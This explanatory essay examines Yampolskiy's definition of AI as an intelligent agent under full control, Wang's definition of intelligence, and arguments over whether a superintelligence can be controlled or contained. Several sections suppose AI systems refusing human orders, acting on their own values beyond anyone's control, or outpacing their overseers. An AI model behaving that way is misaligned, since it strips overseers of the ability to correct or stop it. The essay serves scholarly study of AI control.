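# Yampolskiy's definition of artificial intelligence as a fully controlled agent

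## Pei Wang's definition of intelligence and the replies it drew (2019–2020)

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the name of both a research field and the systems its researchers build. The phrase dates from a 1955 proposal for a summer meeting at Dartmouth College, and researchers have never agreed on what it means. Some want a machine that works like a brain, while others want one that solves hard problems by almost any method. In 2020 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed an unusual definition of an artificial intelligence as an intelligent agent under full control. An agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of goals. Yampolskiy made the proposal in a three-page reply to a much longer paper, and the reply is hard to follow without that paper.

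The longer paper is by Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia, who has worked since the 1990s on a reasoning program called NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System). Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the lack of a definition causes harm. People who mean different things by "AI" can't agree on how to build it or on which tests would show progress, and governments were already proposing rules for something nobody had clearly defined. Many researchers are unconcerned, since physics and biology developed without being defined first. Wang partly agrees, but he thinks anyone who claims to be doing AI has chosen a goal, and with it a definition, even if they never wrote it down.

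### What a working definition is for

A dictionary definition describes how people use a word. Wang thinks one is easy to give for AI: it is whatever AI researchers have been doing. That is enough for a journal reviewer deciding whether a manuscript is on topic, but it doesn't help someone decide what to build. A working definition states how its author will use the word, which sets a target for research. Philosophers call such a definition stipulative, and nobody can refute it by pointing to a dictionary because its author doesn't claim to describe common usage.

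Wang judges working definitions by criteria taken from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced a similar confusion over the word "probability" in 1950. Carnap held that we should ask whether such a definition is more satisfactory than its rivals, since it makes little sense to ask whether it is right or wrong. He gave four standards for judging how satisfactory a definition is.

The definition should stay close to common usage. An ordinary human being must count as intelligent, and a program that sorts a list should not, because hardly anyone would call it intelligent. Animals and Martians must be able to qualify, so human biology can't be part of the definition. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies the same standards to six definitions and gives the time someone needs to run 100 metres as an example of a definition that fails this standard. It might meet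 every other standard, but it wouldn't describe what people mean by intelligence. A definition can still depart somewhat from common usage. Carnap's example was "fish", a word that once covered whales and seals, until zoologists found a narrower concept more useful.

Wang also says a good definition should draw a sharp boundary, ideally with a condition that settles every realistic case. Defining intelligence through "mind" or "thinking" doesn't do this, because those words need defining just as much. The definition should be fruitful, meaning that it helps a builder decide which features of the human mind to reproduce and which to ignore. It should also be simple, because simple concepts are easier to use. Wang admits that these standards conflict and that researchers weigh them differently, so a reader can accept all four and still reject his definition.

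### Adaptation with too little knowledge and time

Wang contrasts traditional programs, which are written to do something in one predetermined, correct way, with minds, which do their best with whatever they have. Based on this contrast, he defines a system as intelligent to the degree that it can "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources", a definition he first gave in 1995. It applies to any system that processes information, which includes computers, robots and many animals, according to a lay summary by SciPod.

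In Wang's sense, a system has sufficient knowledge when it already has a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources when it has enough of them, chiefly time, to run that procedure. Intelligence is for cases where knowledge or resources are insufficient, and Wang sets three requirements for working under those conditions. The system has to be finite, with roughly constant speed and memory that it must budget. It has to work in real time, since new tasks can arrive at any moment, even while it is busy, and an answer loses value the later it comes. It also has to be open, with no advance restrictions on what people may tell it or ask of it, as long as the input comes in a form it can accept. It has to respond reasonably even when new information contradicts its beliefs or a new task lies outside all its skills.

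Adaptation, the other half of the definition, means using past experience to predict what comes next and dividing limited resources among unlimited demands. Wang uses the word only for changes within the lifetime of a single system, so the evolution of a species doesn't count. Adaptation is also an attempt that may fail. A sensible adjustment can make things worse if the future is unlike the past, but Wang would still call it adaptive because he judges it by the experience the system had at the time.

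By Wang's definition, a bakery program that plans delivery rounds has no intelligence if it holds a complete map and runs a standard algorithm that always finds the shortest round and returns the same round for the same orders. A second program might start with half a map, receive new orders while it is still working on earlier ones, and have to produce a plan by six, when the vans leave. If the baker asks it to work out why customers on one street keep complaining, a task it has never had before, it forms a tentative answer from the data it has and revises that answer when more complaints arrive. This program qualifies as intelligent, even if its rounds are longer than the first program's. It still qualifies if its past experience leads it to a mistake, such as sending a van over a bridge that had been quick all month but closed overnight. If it could handle only delivery orders, however,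 it would fail Wang's condition of openness, even though it learns.

For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, which he calls instinct in animals and computation in computers. He doesn't dismiss fixed abilities, since a fixed program is usually simpler and more efficient than an intelligent one where little changes. Neither is useful where everything changes unpredictably, so intelligence is most useful between these extremes. In his online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he gives the example of chess programs, which reach master level but can usually do little else. He thinks conventional computers have enough computing power but lack the flexibility and originality of a human mind.

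This boundary leaves out much of what people in 2019 called AI. Engineers typically trained a neural network and then used it as a fixed algorithm, and Wang noted that such methods had trouble learning piece by piece as new data came in. A network fixed in this way looks rather like the bakery's first program. Leaving such systems out counts against the definition by Wang's own first standard, closeness to common usage. He defends the definition by arguing that a working definition need not cover every way people use a word.

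### Legg and Hutter's alternative, and the missing controller

The most exact rival definition that Wang discusses is a formula from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which they based on the essential features of well-known informal definitions of human intelligence. They define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula adds up the reward that an agent can expect to earn across all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. It therefore measures success, whereas Wang counts the attempt. Legg and Hutter also refuse to build in limits on time or memory, arguing that people don't normally judge intelligence by the resources it uses. Their ideal agent, AIXI, has infinite computing power and in effect checks every possibility. Wang hardly considers this intelligence, since every intelligence test he knows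 of has an explicit or implicit time limit, and people don't usually think it clever to try everything and pick the best. The bakery's first program would be slightly intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition but not at all by Wang's.

Neither Legg and Hutter's definition nor Wang's mentions who controls the system. Legg and Hutter express goals as rewards, regardless of who provides them. In Wang's NARS, new tasks come partly from outside and partly from the system's own reasoning. An obedient assistant and a machine that nobody can switch off could be equally intelligent under either definition.

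Wang touches on the subject in two places. In the first, he discusses superintelligence, a system more capable than any human in virtually all intellectual tasks, and mentions the worry that such machines would become too intelligent for people to comprehend, let alone control. He answers that this depends on how intelligence is defined. If it is the set of problems a system can solve, machines may well overtake people, perhaps inevitably. If it is a set of principles, as he believes, then whoever builds an intelligent machine already understands those principles, and the machine stays comprehensible however powerful it becomes. This is weak reassurance, because knowing how a system learns doesn't tell anyone what it will have learned. Wang himself writes that NARS, given the same task twice, may process it differently and reach a different result.

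In his conclusion, he also distinguishes systems whose behaviour their designers have completely determined from systems that get most of their knowledge, including moral knowledge, from their own experience. He argues that regulators cannot and should not treat the two in the same way. Under his definition, only a system that learns from experience is intelligent, which has the awkward consequence that the machines that count as intelligent are those whose behaviour the designer has not settled beforehand.

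### A survey and twenty commentaries

Monett and Lewis had already reported, in *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the first results of a survey on defining machine intelligence, in which 58.6% of 567 respondents agreed with Wang's definition. That is a lot of agreement for a field with hundreds of recorded definitions, but the respondents were professionals from a range of sectors, so the figure doesn't measure specialist opinion. Researchers still consider adaptation important. In a newer survey, *Research Community Perspectives* (2025), the criteria of intelligence on which 303 researchers agreed most were generalization, adaptability and reasoning. These criteria don't include a shortage of knowledge and resources, which is the more distinctive half of Wang's definition.

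Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis, who ran the 2018 survey, then joined Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher at Reykjavik University, to edit a special issue of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, where Wang's paper had appeared. They invited 110 experts to comment on the paper and received twenty commentaries. These appeared with a response from Wang in March 2020, in *Special Issue “On Defining Artificial Intelligence”* (Monett, Lewis and colleagues, 2020). The contributors, who included Shane Legg as well as François Chollet and Richard Sutton, both prominent in machine learning, did not reach a consensus.

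Some commentators wanted to adjust Wang's definition. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, thought that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to Legg and Hutter's. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, kept Wang's phrase and added the qualifier "discretionarily constrained".

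Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubted that the field needed a single definition. In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, Stone (2020) was happy to accept Wang's as "a" definition but not as "the" definition. He favoured an inclusive field and worried that a narrow definition would become an excuse to exclude other people's work. He also complained that Wang's definition failed Wang's own standard of exactness, because it doesn't stand alone: a reader needs two and a half pages of explanation to learn what "insufficient knowledge and resources" means. The objection is fair, since nobody could infer the condition of openness from the definition's wording alone. Wang hoped that a clear definition would help policymakers see what AI can do, but Stone preferred that researchers tell them AI is not one thing and that they write rules sector by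 sector.

### The "A" in AI

William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, raised the more basic objection that Wang's paper defines only intelligence, though its title is about defining artificial intelligence. Wang had written that how to interpret the "A" in "AI" "is not a big issue", which Rapaport (2020) called a mistake in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*.

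Wang argued that switching to "computer intelligence" would hardly change the underlying problem, since the difficulty lies in the idea of intelligence and not in the choice of words. That is fair up to a point, but it assumes that "artificial" means "in a computer". Rapaport pointed out that philosophers have argued over exactly this. John Searle argued in 1980, on biological grounds, that a machine can't have a mind merely by running a program. As Rapaport puts it, the consequence is that an AI is not intelligent, precisely because it is artificial. Anyone who wants to answer Searle has to explain what makes an AI artificial.

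Wang holds that intelligence works differently from computation, yet he wants to build it in a computer, which runs on algorithms. His answer is that each small step in NARS follows an algorithm, but the steps combine afresh for every problem, so no single algorithm solves a whole type of problem. Rapaport asked who had ever said that one should. He wrote that AI researchers have relied on heuristics from the start, and that a heuristic is a precise algorithm that gives a good enough answer to a problem it doesn't strictly solve. The two men are partly addressing different questions. Wang cares about whether the system changes with experience, and a heuristic can be precise without ever changing.

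Rapaport proposes replacing "artificial" with "computational" and "intelligence" with "cognition". He defines AI as computational cognition, the branch of computer science that tries to understand cognition, human or otherwise, in computational terms. Cognition here includes belief, language, learning, memory, perception, planning, consciousness and emotion. The central question is how much of cognition is computable, and the working assumption is that all of it is. A process counts as computable if some algorithm gives the same outputs for the same inputs, so AI could reproduce what a brain does even if the brain itself does not run on algorithms.

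Wang had already objected to defining intelligence through such vague terms. Rapaport answers that making them precise is part of AI research, and that each will become precise to the extent that the research succeeds. That is a reasonable way to describe a field, but the definition gives no test for whether a particular machine is an AI.

Still, Rapaport had found a real gap. A definition of intelligence describes what people, crows and some machines might have in common, so "artificial" needs its own definition to set the machines apart. The obvious definitions apply to different things. If "artificial" means made by people, then a thinking brain that scientists grew from cells in a laboratory would be an artificial intelligence. If it means computational, the laboratory brain probably wouldn't count, but a Martian's computer would. Neither definition depends on whether anyone controls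 the system. Yampolskiy, writing in the same special issue, defined the "A" entirely in terms of that control.

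## Yampolskiy's reply: what full control adds to intelligence (February 2020)

Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety at the University of Louisville, replied to Wang on pages 68 to 70 of the journal's February 2020 special issue, which Monett and colleagues published on 3 March. He added the condition of full control to Wang's theory of intelligence rather than offering a rival one. For Yampolskiy, the "A" in "AI" distinguishes an intelligence under someone's control from an uncontrolled one.

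### Two conditions joined by "and"

In logical form, x is an artificial intelligence if and only if x is intelligent and under full control, so x must meet both conditions and no others.

The intelligence condition excludes ordinary software. A spreadsheet does exactly what its user tells it to do, but it doesn't adapt, so by Wang's definition it has no intelligence and can't be an AI. The control condition excludes all other intelligent things, including people, crows, any extraterrestrials, and machines that their owners no longer control.

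The conjunction doesn't require x to be a machine or to have been made by anybody. The laboratory-grown brain would be an AI if and only if the scientists fully controlled it. This fills the gap that Rapaport found, but it takes "artificial" a long way from its usual meaning. The word normally refers to a thing's origin, and an artificial flower stays artificial whoever owns it. Perhaps the best justification is that people make artefacts for a purpose, so an artefact is at somebody's disposal in a way that a wild animal isn't. That justification works well for hammers but less well for a thing that learns.

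Wang requires a system to learn from experience, which makes it harder for an owner to predict and control. The two conditions are still compatible, because an owner can have full control without using it. An owner could let a system learn for months and still control it fully, provided the owner could find out what it had learned and overwrite it. That would take a lot of work, which isn't needed for a system that doesn't learn, such as a spreadsheet.

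### What full control demands

Yampolskiy meant more by "control" than having an off switch. In July 2020, he released two versions of a paper on whether people can control advanced AI at all. One of them, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), lists what complete control would require.

The controller should be able to set the system's level of intelligence, for instance to an IQ range of 70–80, well below the human average of 100, or of 160–170, above nearly everyone. The low setting makes the demand much stricter, because full control then requires being able to lower the system's intelligence as well as raise it.

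The controller should also be able to disable individual abilities. A laboratory might want an assistant that can plan experiments but can't write computer code, and full control lets it remove the coding ability without damaging the planning ability.

The list also includes time discounting, the rate at which a reward loses value for an agent as the wait for it grows. In the usual formula, a reward r that arrives after t steps is worth γᵗ × r now, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. A reward of 100 that is ten steps away is worth about 90 now if γ is 0.99, but only about 0.1 if γ is 0.5. So γ determines whether the agent cares about next year or only about the next few minutes, and an agent that cares about next year has more reason to put up with inconvenient orders today and wait.

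The controller also chooses the system's values and its final goals (the things it pursues for their own sake), and has ultimate authority over what it does.

An off switch gives its owner crude control at most, because the owner can stop the system but can't change what it wants. *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2020), the longer version of the paper, describes two families of methods for controlling a superintelligence. Capability control limits the harm a system can do, with a restricted environment, a shut-off mechanism or a tripwire. Motivational control tries to design a system that doesn't want to do harm. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control is a temporary measure at best. His own list requires both kinds of control and more, since even a system that sincerely wished everyone well would fail to meet it if its owner couldn't change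 its wishes.

The list covers the controller's power over the machine but not the purpose of that power. A fraudster who could set all these properties in a machine would have full control of it, and the machine would meet Yampolskiy's definition of AI. Full control therefore does not guarantee safety, at least for anyone other than the controller.

### A tic-tac-toe program

Yampolskiy gives one example of a system that meets the standard, a static program that plays tic-tac-toe. He calls it "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe" because people can verify it by reading its source code. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds a cross or a nought, so the board has at most 3⁹, or 19,683, arrangements, and a programmer can check what the program does in all of them.

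The program meets the control condition as long as somebody actually controls it. But under Wang's definition it fails the intelligence condition, just as the bakery's fixed program did. So Yampolskiy's clearest example of full control isn't an AI by the control definition, although he calls it one in the same sentence. He could avoid this by using a looser definition of intelligence. By Legg and Hutter's formula, the program is very slightly intelligent, so it would then count as an AI.

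*On Controllability of AI* includes a paradox about the order "Disobey!". If the system obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has done as it was told. Either way, the person giving the order can't get a system that simply follows instructions. The tic-tac-toe program avoids this paradox because it is so simple that the only input it accepts is a move. But Wang's condition of openness means that any system that is intelligent in his sense can receive the order.

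The paradox shows that "full" control can't cover literally every order somebody might utter. But it concerns one peculiar sentence, and a defender can define full control as power over every order that can logically be carried out. That definition gives up nothing of practical value.

### A human employee

An employee is intelligent by anybody's definition, so whether she counts as an artificial intelligence under Yampolskiy's definition depends on control. An employer can give instructions, withhold a bonus and dismiss people, but can't set an accountant's IQ to 160, delete her ability to speak French or decide how much she cares about her pension. She can also resign. She fails the control condition on nearly every item, so the definition correctly excludes her.

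Under the control definition, though, she isn't an AI because her employer's control over her is limited, whereas most people would say it's because she is a human being who was born and grew up. If a future implant allowed the employer to set all those properties, she would become an AI with the same body and memories, which is hard to accept. Yampolskiy could avoid this result by adding that an AI must be something people made, but that would lengthen the definition and make the meaning of "artificial" depend partly on origin again.

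### An assistant that refuses an order

If an office assistant is intelligent in Wang's sense but refuses its user's order to email every customer's home address to a stranger, is it still an AI?

The refusal alone doesn't show whether the assistant is an AI by the control definition, because the user would see the same polite "no" in two different cases. In the first, the company that built the assistant chose to have it protect customers' data and could quickly remove that behaviour. The user doesn't control the assistant, but the company does, and the refusal is an instance of that control. In the second, the assistant worked out its own views on privacy, and nobody, including the company, can get it to send the addresses. It may be behaving better than its owners would, but it is not an AI by this definition because nobody has final control over it.

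Yampolskiy's July paper distinguishes four types of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for orders and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would do them good. The passenger's comfort may well improve from one type to the next, but they have less say over the car, and under delegated control the car is in charge.

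*On Controllability of AI* also accepts that an aligned system may refuse an order. An assistant that acts on what its user would want, all things considered, will sometimes decline what the user asks for. If full control includes the final decision, a system that refuses orders because it is well aligned may not count as an AI under Yampolskiy's definition, unless somebody can still overrule it. One of the epigraphs to the longer version, from the Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang, calls for a ban on developing AI that can say "no" to humans. Yampolskiy places it below the scene from *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which the computer HAL refuses to open the pod bay doors.

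### Control by whom?

Wang defines intelligence as a property of a system, whereas control is a relation between a system and somebody else. The phrase "x is under full control" is therefore incomplete because it doesn't specify who has control. The complete form is "y has full control of x". The simplest fix is to say that x is an AI if it is intelligent and some y fully controls it.

Oddly, under this definition a program can stop being an AI and become one again while doing the same work. Suppose one engineer holds the only keys to an intelligent program. It is an AI on Monday, while she fully controls it. It stops being one on Tuesday, when she loses the keys, and becomes one again on Wednesday, when thieves find them and take control.

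One defence is that many useful nouns also depend on something outside the thing they name. A dog that goes wild stops being a pet, even if the dog itself hasn't changed. We keep the word "pet" because it matters whether an animal has an owner, and it surely matters whether a powerful machine has a controller. The definition would also lead an inspector to check things that the code doesn't reveal, such as who holds the access keys.

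Another defence is to replace "controlled" with "controllable". Sugar is soluble even when it is dry, and a program could likewise be controllable even when nobody is controlling it, so it would still count as an AI. This is probably the better version of the definition, and it fits Yampolskiy's July paper, which is about controllability. The drawback is that a machine now running out of control would also count as an AI if somebody could bring it under control.

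Neither defence settles who may be the controller. Full control includes making the final decision, and two parties who disagree can't both do that, so customers don't fully control a company's assistant as long as the company can overrule them. It also isn't obvious that y has to be human. Yampolskiy collects several definitions of the control problem, including one from the economist Joshua Gans, who points out that an AI which switches on a more powerful AI faces a control problem of its own. If the first machine solved that problem, the second would be under full control, and therefore an AI by Yampolskiy's definition, even if no person could influence either of them. Yampolskiy presumably wants human control, but the definition needs to include the word "human".

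### Full control and partial control

Control also comes in degrees, but the definition requires full control. An operator may be able to stop a system but not redirect it, or may get their way in 999 cases out of 1,000. The definition treats such a system the same as one that ignores everybody. It also combines intelligence, which Wang treats as a matter of degree, with full control, which a system either has or lacks.

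Wang wants a definition to draw a sharp boundary, and "full" draws a sharper one than "considerable" or "adequate" would. But it is hard to tell which side of that boundary a system is on. Although one failure shows that control is less than full, no number of successes proves that it is full, except for systems as small as the tic-tac-toe program.

A regulator could make the definition usable by setting a threshold for "full control" in each use, lower for a music recommender than for a power station. Surgeons similarly call an instrument sterile when it meets a standard, without proof that every microbe is dead. Yampolskiy can't easily accept this defence, because he thinks partial control is probably insufficient in most cases and that, where human extinction is at stake, being merely safer is not safe enough. He also argues that safety researchers should study the worst case, which he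 takes to be a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He therefore needs "full" to be literal, so his definition puts a machine that is almost fully controlled in the same class as one that resists control.

### Ordinary usage

People call machines AI without asking who controls them. The researchers who coined the term in 1955 wrote of describing the features of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate them. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) quotes their proposal and classes a superintelligence that improves itself autonomously as one kind of AI. The paper's title is a warning, but under the control definition it would be close to a truism, because a fully autonomous system would not count as AI.

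Yampolskiy doesn't follow his own definition either. In his July paper, he concludes that people can't fully control advanced AI, and in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021), he writes of the limits on "our capability to control AI". In the 2021 paper, he cites his commentary only in a list of works that define intelligence, and he doesn't use the commentary's proposal about the "A" in "AI".

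The obvious reply is that the control definition is stipulative. Rapaport calls a definition forward-looking if it suggests what researchers ought to, or want to, work on. Read this way, the control definition sets a goal for engineering: developers should build intelligent systems, but only ones that somebody fully controls, and should not claim to have built an AI until they can show that it is both intelligent and fully controlled. This is the most attractive reading because it puts the burden of proof on the developer and fits Yampolskiy's complaint that researchers assume they can solve the control problem without having established that a solution exists.

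Still, the definition of a word doesn't have to include a goal. A brake that fails to stop a car is a bad brake, but mechanics still call it a brake because the name helps them know what to repair. Engineers could likewise call an uncontrolled system a bad AI and require full control for a good one, which would be just as demanding a standard.

Carnap's example of the fish doesn't justify the definition either. Zoologists excluded whales from the class because they differ from fish in anatomy and breeding, so the members of the narrower class had more in common. The control definition, however, can put two identical copies of a program in different classes because only one is under someone's control.

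## What the definition implies for "uncontrollable AI" (July 2020–2024)

In *On Controllability of AI*, his paper of July 2020, Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can fully control advanced AI. Combined with the control definition, that claim has an odd result:

1. An AI is an intelligent agent under full control.
2. Nobody can fully control a superintelligence.
3. So no superintelligence is an AI.

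The inference is valid. If nobody can control an agent, then nobody does control it, so the agent is not AI under the definition, and the term "uncontrollable AI" applies to nothing.

"Uncontrollable AI" is a contradiction only because of the definition, as "married bachelor" is, so the contradiction isn't evidence about which machines people can build. If a harbour office defined a ship as a vessel that can't sink, "sinking ship" would become a contradiction, but just as many vessels would sink. Likewise, a superintelligence that ignored everybody would be just as dangerous if it weren't called AI. The substantive claim is the uncontrollability thesis, which holds that nobody can fully control a superintelligence.

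### Uncontrolled and uncontrollable

The program whose engineer lost her keys was uncontrolled, but somebody could still take control of it, so it was not uncontrollable. If the definition requires an AI to be under actual control, "uncontrolled AI" and "uncontrollable AI" are both contradictions. If it requires just that an AI can be controlled, only "uncontrollable AI" is a contradiction.

The difference also matters for the evidence. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the journal version of the July paper, Yampolskiy (2022) counts past failures of AI systems as evidence for his thesis. But a failure shows only that people didn't control that system at that moment, not that nobody could have. His thesis needs the stronger claim that control is impossible, and he does make it, writing that none of the possible designs for a superintelligence is safe.

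Yampolskiy also aims for a mathematical proof of impossibility. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the control problem, who noticed that people call something "impossible" either because somebody has proved it from stated axioms or only because they can't see any way to do it.

### Safety and control in the four types

In his main argument, Yampolskiy considers four types of control, using a self-driving car as the example: explicit (the car brakes on the motorway), implicit (it waits for a safe place), aligned (it finds a rest stop) and delegated (it chooses the gym). He concludes that none is both safe and desirable.

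Explicit control is unsafe because people give bad orders. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), Yampolskiy compared it to a genie granting three wishes that the wisher comes to regret. He then raised the further problem of users with malicious wishes.

Under delegated control, people have no control by definition, and Yampolskiy thinks they wouldn't be safe either. His example is Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence should start by doing what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster". Yampolskiy calls present humanity H0 and the imagined wiser humanity H10000000. He argues that a machine serving H10000000 would be serving strangers, and that the people alive now would have to adopt values they don't hold or be replaced by others who do. Implicit and aligned control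 lie between the extremes and, in his view, trade safety against control without guaranteeing either.

Most of this doesn't support the uncontrollability thesis. Yampolskiy sets out to prove that people can't have complete control without sacrificing safety, but the inference requires that they can't have complete control at all. A superintelligence that carried out every reckless order from its owner would still be an AI by his definition, like the fraudster's machine. The danger of explicit control is a good reason not to want it, but it doesn't show that such control is impossible.

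Yampolskiy's case against delegated control also has a weak step. He argues that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, because an adviser with the same values wouldn't be very useful. But a doctor and her patient can both want him to get well, and she is still useful because she knows which drug to prescribe.

*Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, by Karl von Wendt and Remmelt Ellen, includes a summary of the paper that drew a further objection from a commenter. The commenter accepted that controlling a superintelligence is a severe problem but said Yampolskiy had discussed two extremes and dismissed everything between them in a phrase. That seems right. Bathwater can be too hot or too cold without every temperature in between being wrong. If Yampolskiy means only that no intermediate type comes with a 100% guarantee, he may well be correct, but that is a much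 weaker conclusion than the one he draws.

### The order "Disobey!"

The paradoxical order "Disobey!" concerns control itself, since the machine fails to follow the order whatever it does, but the argument applies far too broadly.

Suppose the programmer of the tic-tac-toe program adds a text box, and the program replies "not understood" to everything except the name of a square. If somebody types "Disobey!", the program doesn't follow the order. By Yampolskiy's reasoning, nobody fully controls it any more, although the programmer can still check everything it does. It would be strange if a text box made that much difference. And if the program remains fully controllable because the order makes no sense, a superintelligence that gives the same answer could be too. The paradox doesn't depend on how intelligent the machine is, so it can't show that superintelligence is a special case.

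Yampolskiy distinguishes "Disobey!" from orders that nobody could fulfil, such as drawing a four-sided triangle, because only "Disobey!" forces a system to disobey by obeying. The logical difference is real, but it's hard to see why it matters for control, since no possible behaviour satisfies either order and the fault lies with the order in both cases.

Yampolskiy took the idea partly from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The theorem applies to any consistent formal system that is rich enough for arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. Such a system contains statements that it can neither prove nor refute. Mathematicians kept proving theorems anyway, a point Yampolskiy makes when he urges safety researchers not to give up.

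### Capability against control

A more serious argument is that control becomes harder as machines become more capable. Yampolskiy proposes that capability and control are related like position and momentum in quantum mechanics, so that increasing one reduces the other. He quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

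In physics the trade-off is exact, because the product of the uncertainties in position and momentum can never fall below a known constant. Yampolskiy offers no such formula and no unit for measuring control, so the comparison is only an analogy. His own car example even counts against it over part of the range. The least capable of the four cars slams on its brakes in the middle of the motorway. A passenger who wants to stop and stay alive needs a car that can find the hard shoulder, so a little more capability gives the passenger better control. Wiener's remark is also about extremes and doesn't establish how much intelligence can go with how much subservience.

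Wiener made a better argument, based on speed. He warned that learning machines may develop strategies faster than their programmers can follow, so that human criticism comes far too late to make a difference. This is a reason to expect control to weaken as capability grows, because machines can make decisions faster while their overseers' speed of understanding stays fixed. But it is a practical difficulty and doesn't prove that no design could slow the machine down when it matters.

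Yampolskiy adds that whatever controls a superintelligence would have to be at least as intelligent as the superintelligence. People would then need a controlled super-superintelligence before they could build a controlled superintelligence, and so on without end. He considers one apparent exception, babies, who are looked after by far more capable adults, but he says that babies aren't in control. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that being well looked after amounts to control, but it doesn't establish that the more intelligent party always ends up in charge. Ministers, for example, control weapons laboratories full of people who are better at physics than they are. Yampolskiy could correctly reply that such gaps are tiny compared with the one he has in mind, but nobody has evidence either way about a gap that large.

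He also offers a short proof that superintelligence is unpredictable. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. At most, this rules out predicting every decision. A beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can safely predict who will win. An operator needs to know whether the machine will stop when told to, and that may likewise be much easier to establish than the rest of its behaviour.

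### What undecidability rules out

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), which Yampolskiy quotes at length, contains the nearest thing to a theorem in the debate. Its argument starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program and input.

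Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a perfect harm detector, a program that reports whether running any given program on any given input would harm people. For any program T and input I, one can write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and, if T ever finishes, does something harmful. The new program harms people if and only if T halts on I. A perfect harm detector would therefore solve the halting problem, so nobody can write one.

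The proof is sound, but Yampolskiy notes that it covers only arbitrary programs. "Undecidable" means that no single test gives the right answer in every case, though programmers can often prove that a particular program halts.

The paper's definition of containment is also demanding. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if some strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A guard who blocked everything he couldn't prove harmless would let no harm through, and most people would be glad to have him, but he would fail this definition because he would sometimes block harmless actions.

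They expected the objection that engineers can stick to programs they know how to check, as they already do with train scheduling software. They answer that a superintelligence must be able to run any computation and take the state of the world as its input, or it would be no help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. This moves the argument from logic to usefulness. A laptop can also run any program, yet it has a particular operating system, whose makers can restrict what other programs do. Theorems about halting cannot settle whether a restricted superintelligence would still be worth having.

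Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept the theorem in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) but draw the opposite lesson. They propose combining a small set of components proven safe, only in ways that preserve the proof. This yields an infinite family of provably safe systems, even though no test can sort all possible systems into safe and unsafe. Their example is a feed-forward neural network, a program that passes its input once through a fixed series of multiplications and additions and so always halts. If the input is L bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs. This is infeasible in practice, because an input of 300 bits, less than forty characters of text, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values.

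Melo, Máximo and colleagues therefore suggest attaching a judge, a second program that inspects each output and replaces any bad one with a harmless substitute. This guarantees that nothing the judge would reject gets out. But somebody has to write a judge that recognises harm, which is much of the original problem. The guarantee also lapses when engineers put the network in a loop so that it can act as an agent, because the loop may never end, so they add a hard limit on the number of steps. The title of the published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), somewhat overstates the result, since the method makes safety checkable without making anything safe. But it does show that the halting problem doesn't rule out every design.

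Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had made a similar reply. He wrote that if people had to control a superintelligent machine that arrived from outer space, their chances would be roughly zero, but they get to design the machine. Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but denies that it holds in practice. A leading machine-learning conference draws more than 10,000 people and its safety workshop perhaps 100, so he gives safety-minded researchers a 1% chance of building the first general AI. If they are ten times as productive as everyone else, the figure rises to about 9%. In the other 91% of cases, he says, people will be dealing with an arbitrary AI.

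In the theorem, "arbitrary" means that a test has to work for every possible program, but in Yampolskiy's reply it means that the builders weren't thinking about safety. A careless team still produces one particular program, which other people can study, restrict or decline to run. The estimate is also about what is likely, while the thesis is about what is possible, and if no safe design exists, it makes no difference who builds the AI first.

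### Control that is less than full

Yampolskiy quotes several researchers who think control is achievable. Yudkowsky wrote that it should be possible "in principle and in difficult practice" to build a superintelligence that keeps the preferences its programmers chose as it improves itself. He would feel relaxed about the problem given 200 years to work on it and no penalty for failure. He pointed out that a claim of impossibility covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single success would refute it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued that early failures are weak evidence, because researchers usually either solve cleanly stated problems about algorithms or prove them impossible within ten years. Russell called the safety problem "feasible but not easy".

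Yampolskiy answers that these are opinions and that the burden of proof lies with the optimists. He's right that none of them offers a proof, but that doesn't show that AI is uncontrollable. His thesis is a sweeping claim that needs its own proof.

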